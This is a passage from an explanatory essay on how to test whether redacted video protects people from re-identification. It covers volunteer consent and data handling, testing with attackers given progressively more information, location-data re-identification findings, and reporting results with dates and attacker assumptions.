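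The second objection is that a privacy test needs clear footage of people together with their names, which is what redaction is meant to keep private. Using volunteers avoids exposing real sources. For the museum footage in *Generative Video Anonymization*, the researchers got approval from their university's ethics committee and informed consent from the participants, put up signs for other visitors, and stored the data locally with restricted access. A tester should do the same, and delete the names once the client no longer needs them for retesting.

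Using consenting volunteers still leaves some problems. Uploading a clip to a commercial model discloses it to another company, so the volunteers have to agree to that or the tester has to run the models on its own computers. An agent may collect details about people who never volunteered, including anyone it names by mistake. The tester can limit this by recording only whether each name was right. Volunteers may also differ from the people who most need protection. The test would probably overstate what a stranger could find about someone in hiding, who is likely to have fewer photographs online than someone happy to join a study.

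Nobody knows what information attackers will have in future, and this is the hardest objection to answer. NIST concedes that it makes the future risk of re-identification ultimately impossible to quantify. A test can still show how quickly protection breaks down as attackers learn more. The tester could start by giving them only the redacted clip, then add web search, a clear picture of the person from the same day, and finally a list of 20 people that includes the right one. If the share of volunteers named rises only from 2% to 5% over these steps, the method still protects most people when attackers have this extra information. If it jumps from 2% to 60% when attackers get the clear picture, the method's safety depends on nobody else having filmed the march.

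Research on location data shows how much one more detail can matter. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that knowing four points, each a time and place, would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Their lower bound was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Video clues are less exact than phone records, but the result is a reason not to rely on a large population for protection when attackers can keep adding details.

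The client should therefore publish any result with its date and the attackers' tools and information. Bharadwaj and colleagues do this for the attacker they assume in StablePrivacy. A broadcaster might report that in December 2026, colleagues working without a list named none of 60 distinctive volunteers in its redacted street footage, but named nine when they had a clear picture from the same day. An editor who knew that bystanders had filmed the march would have good reason to cover the whole jacket.
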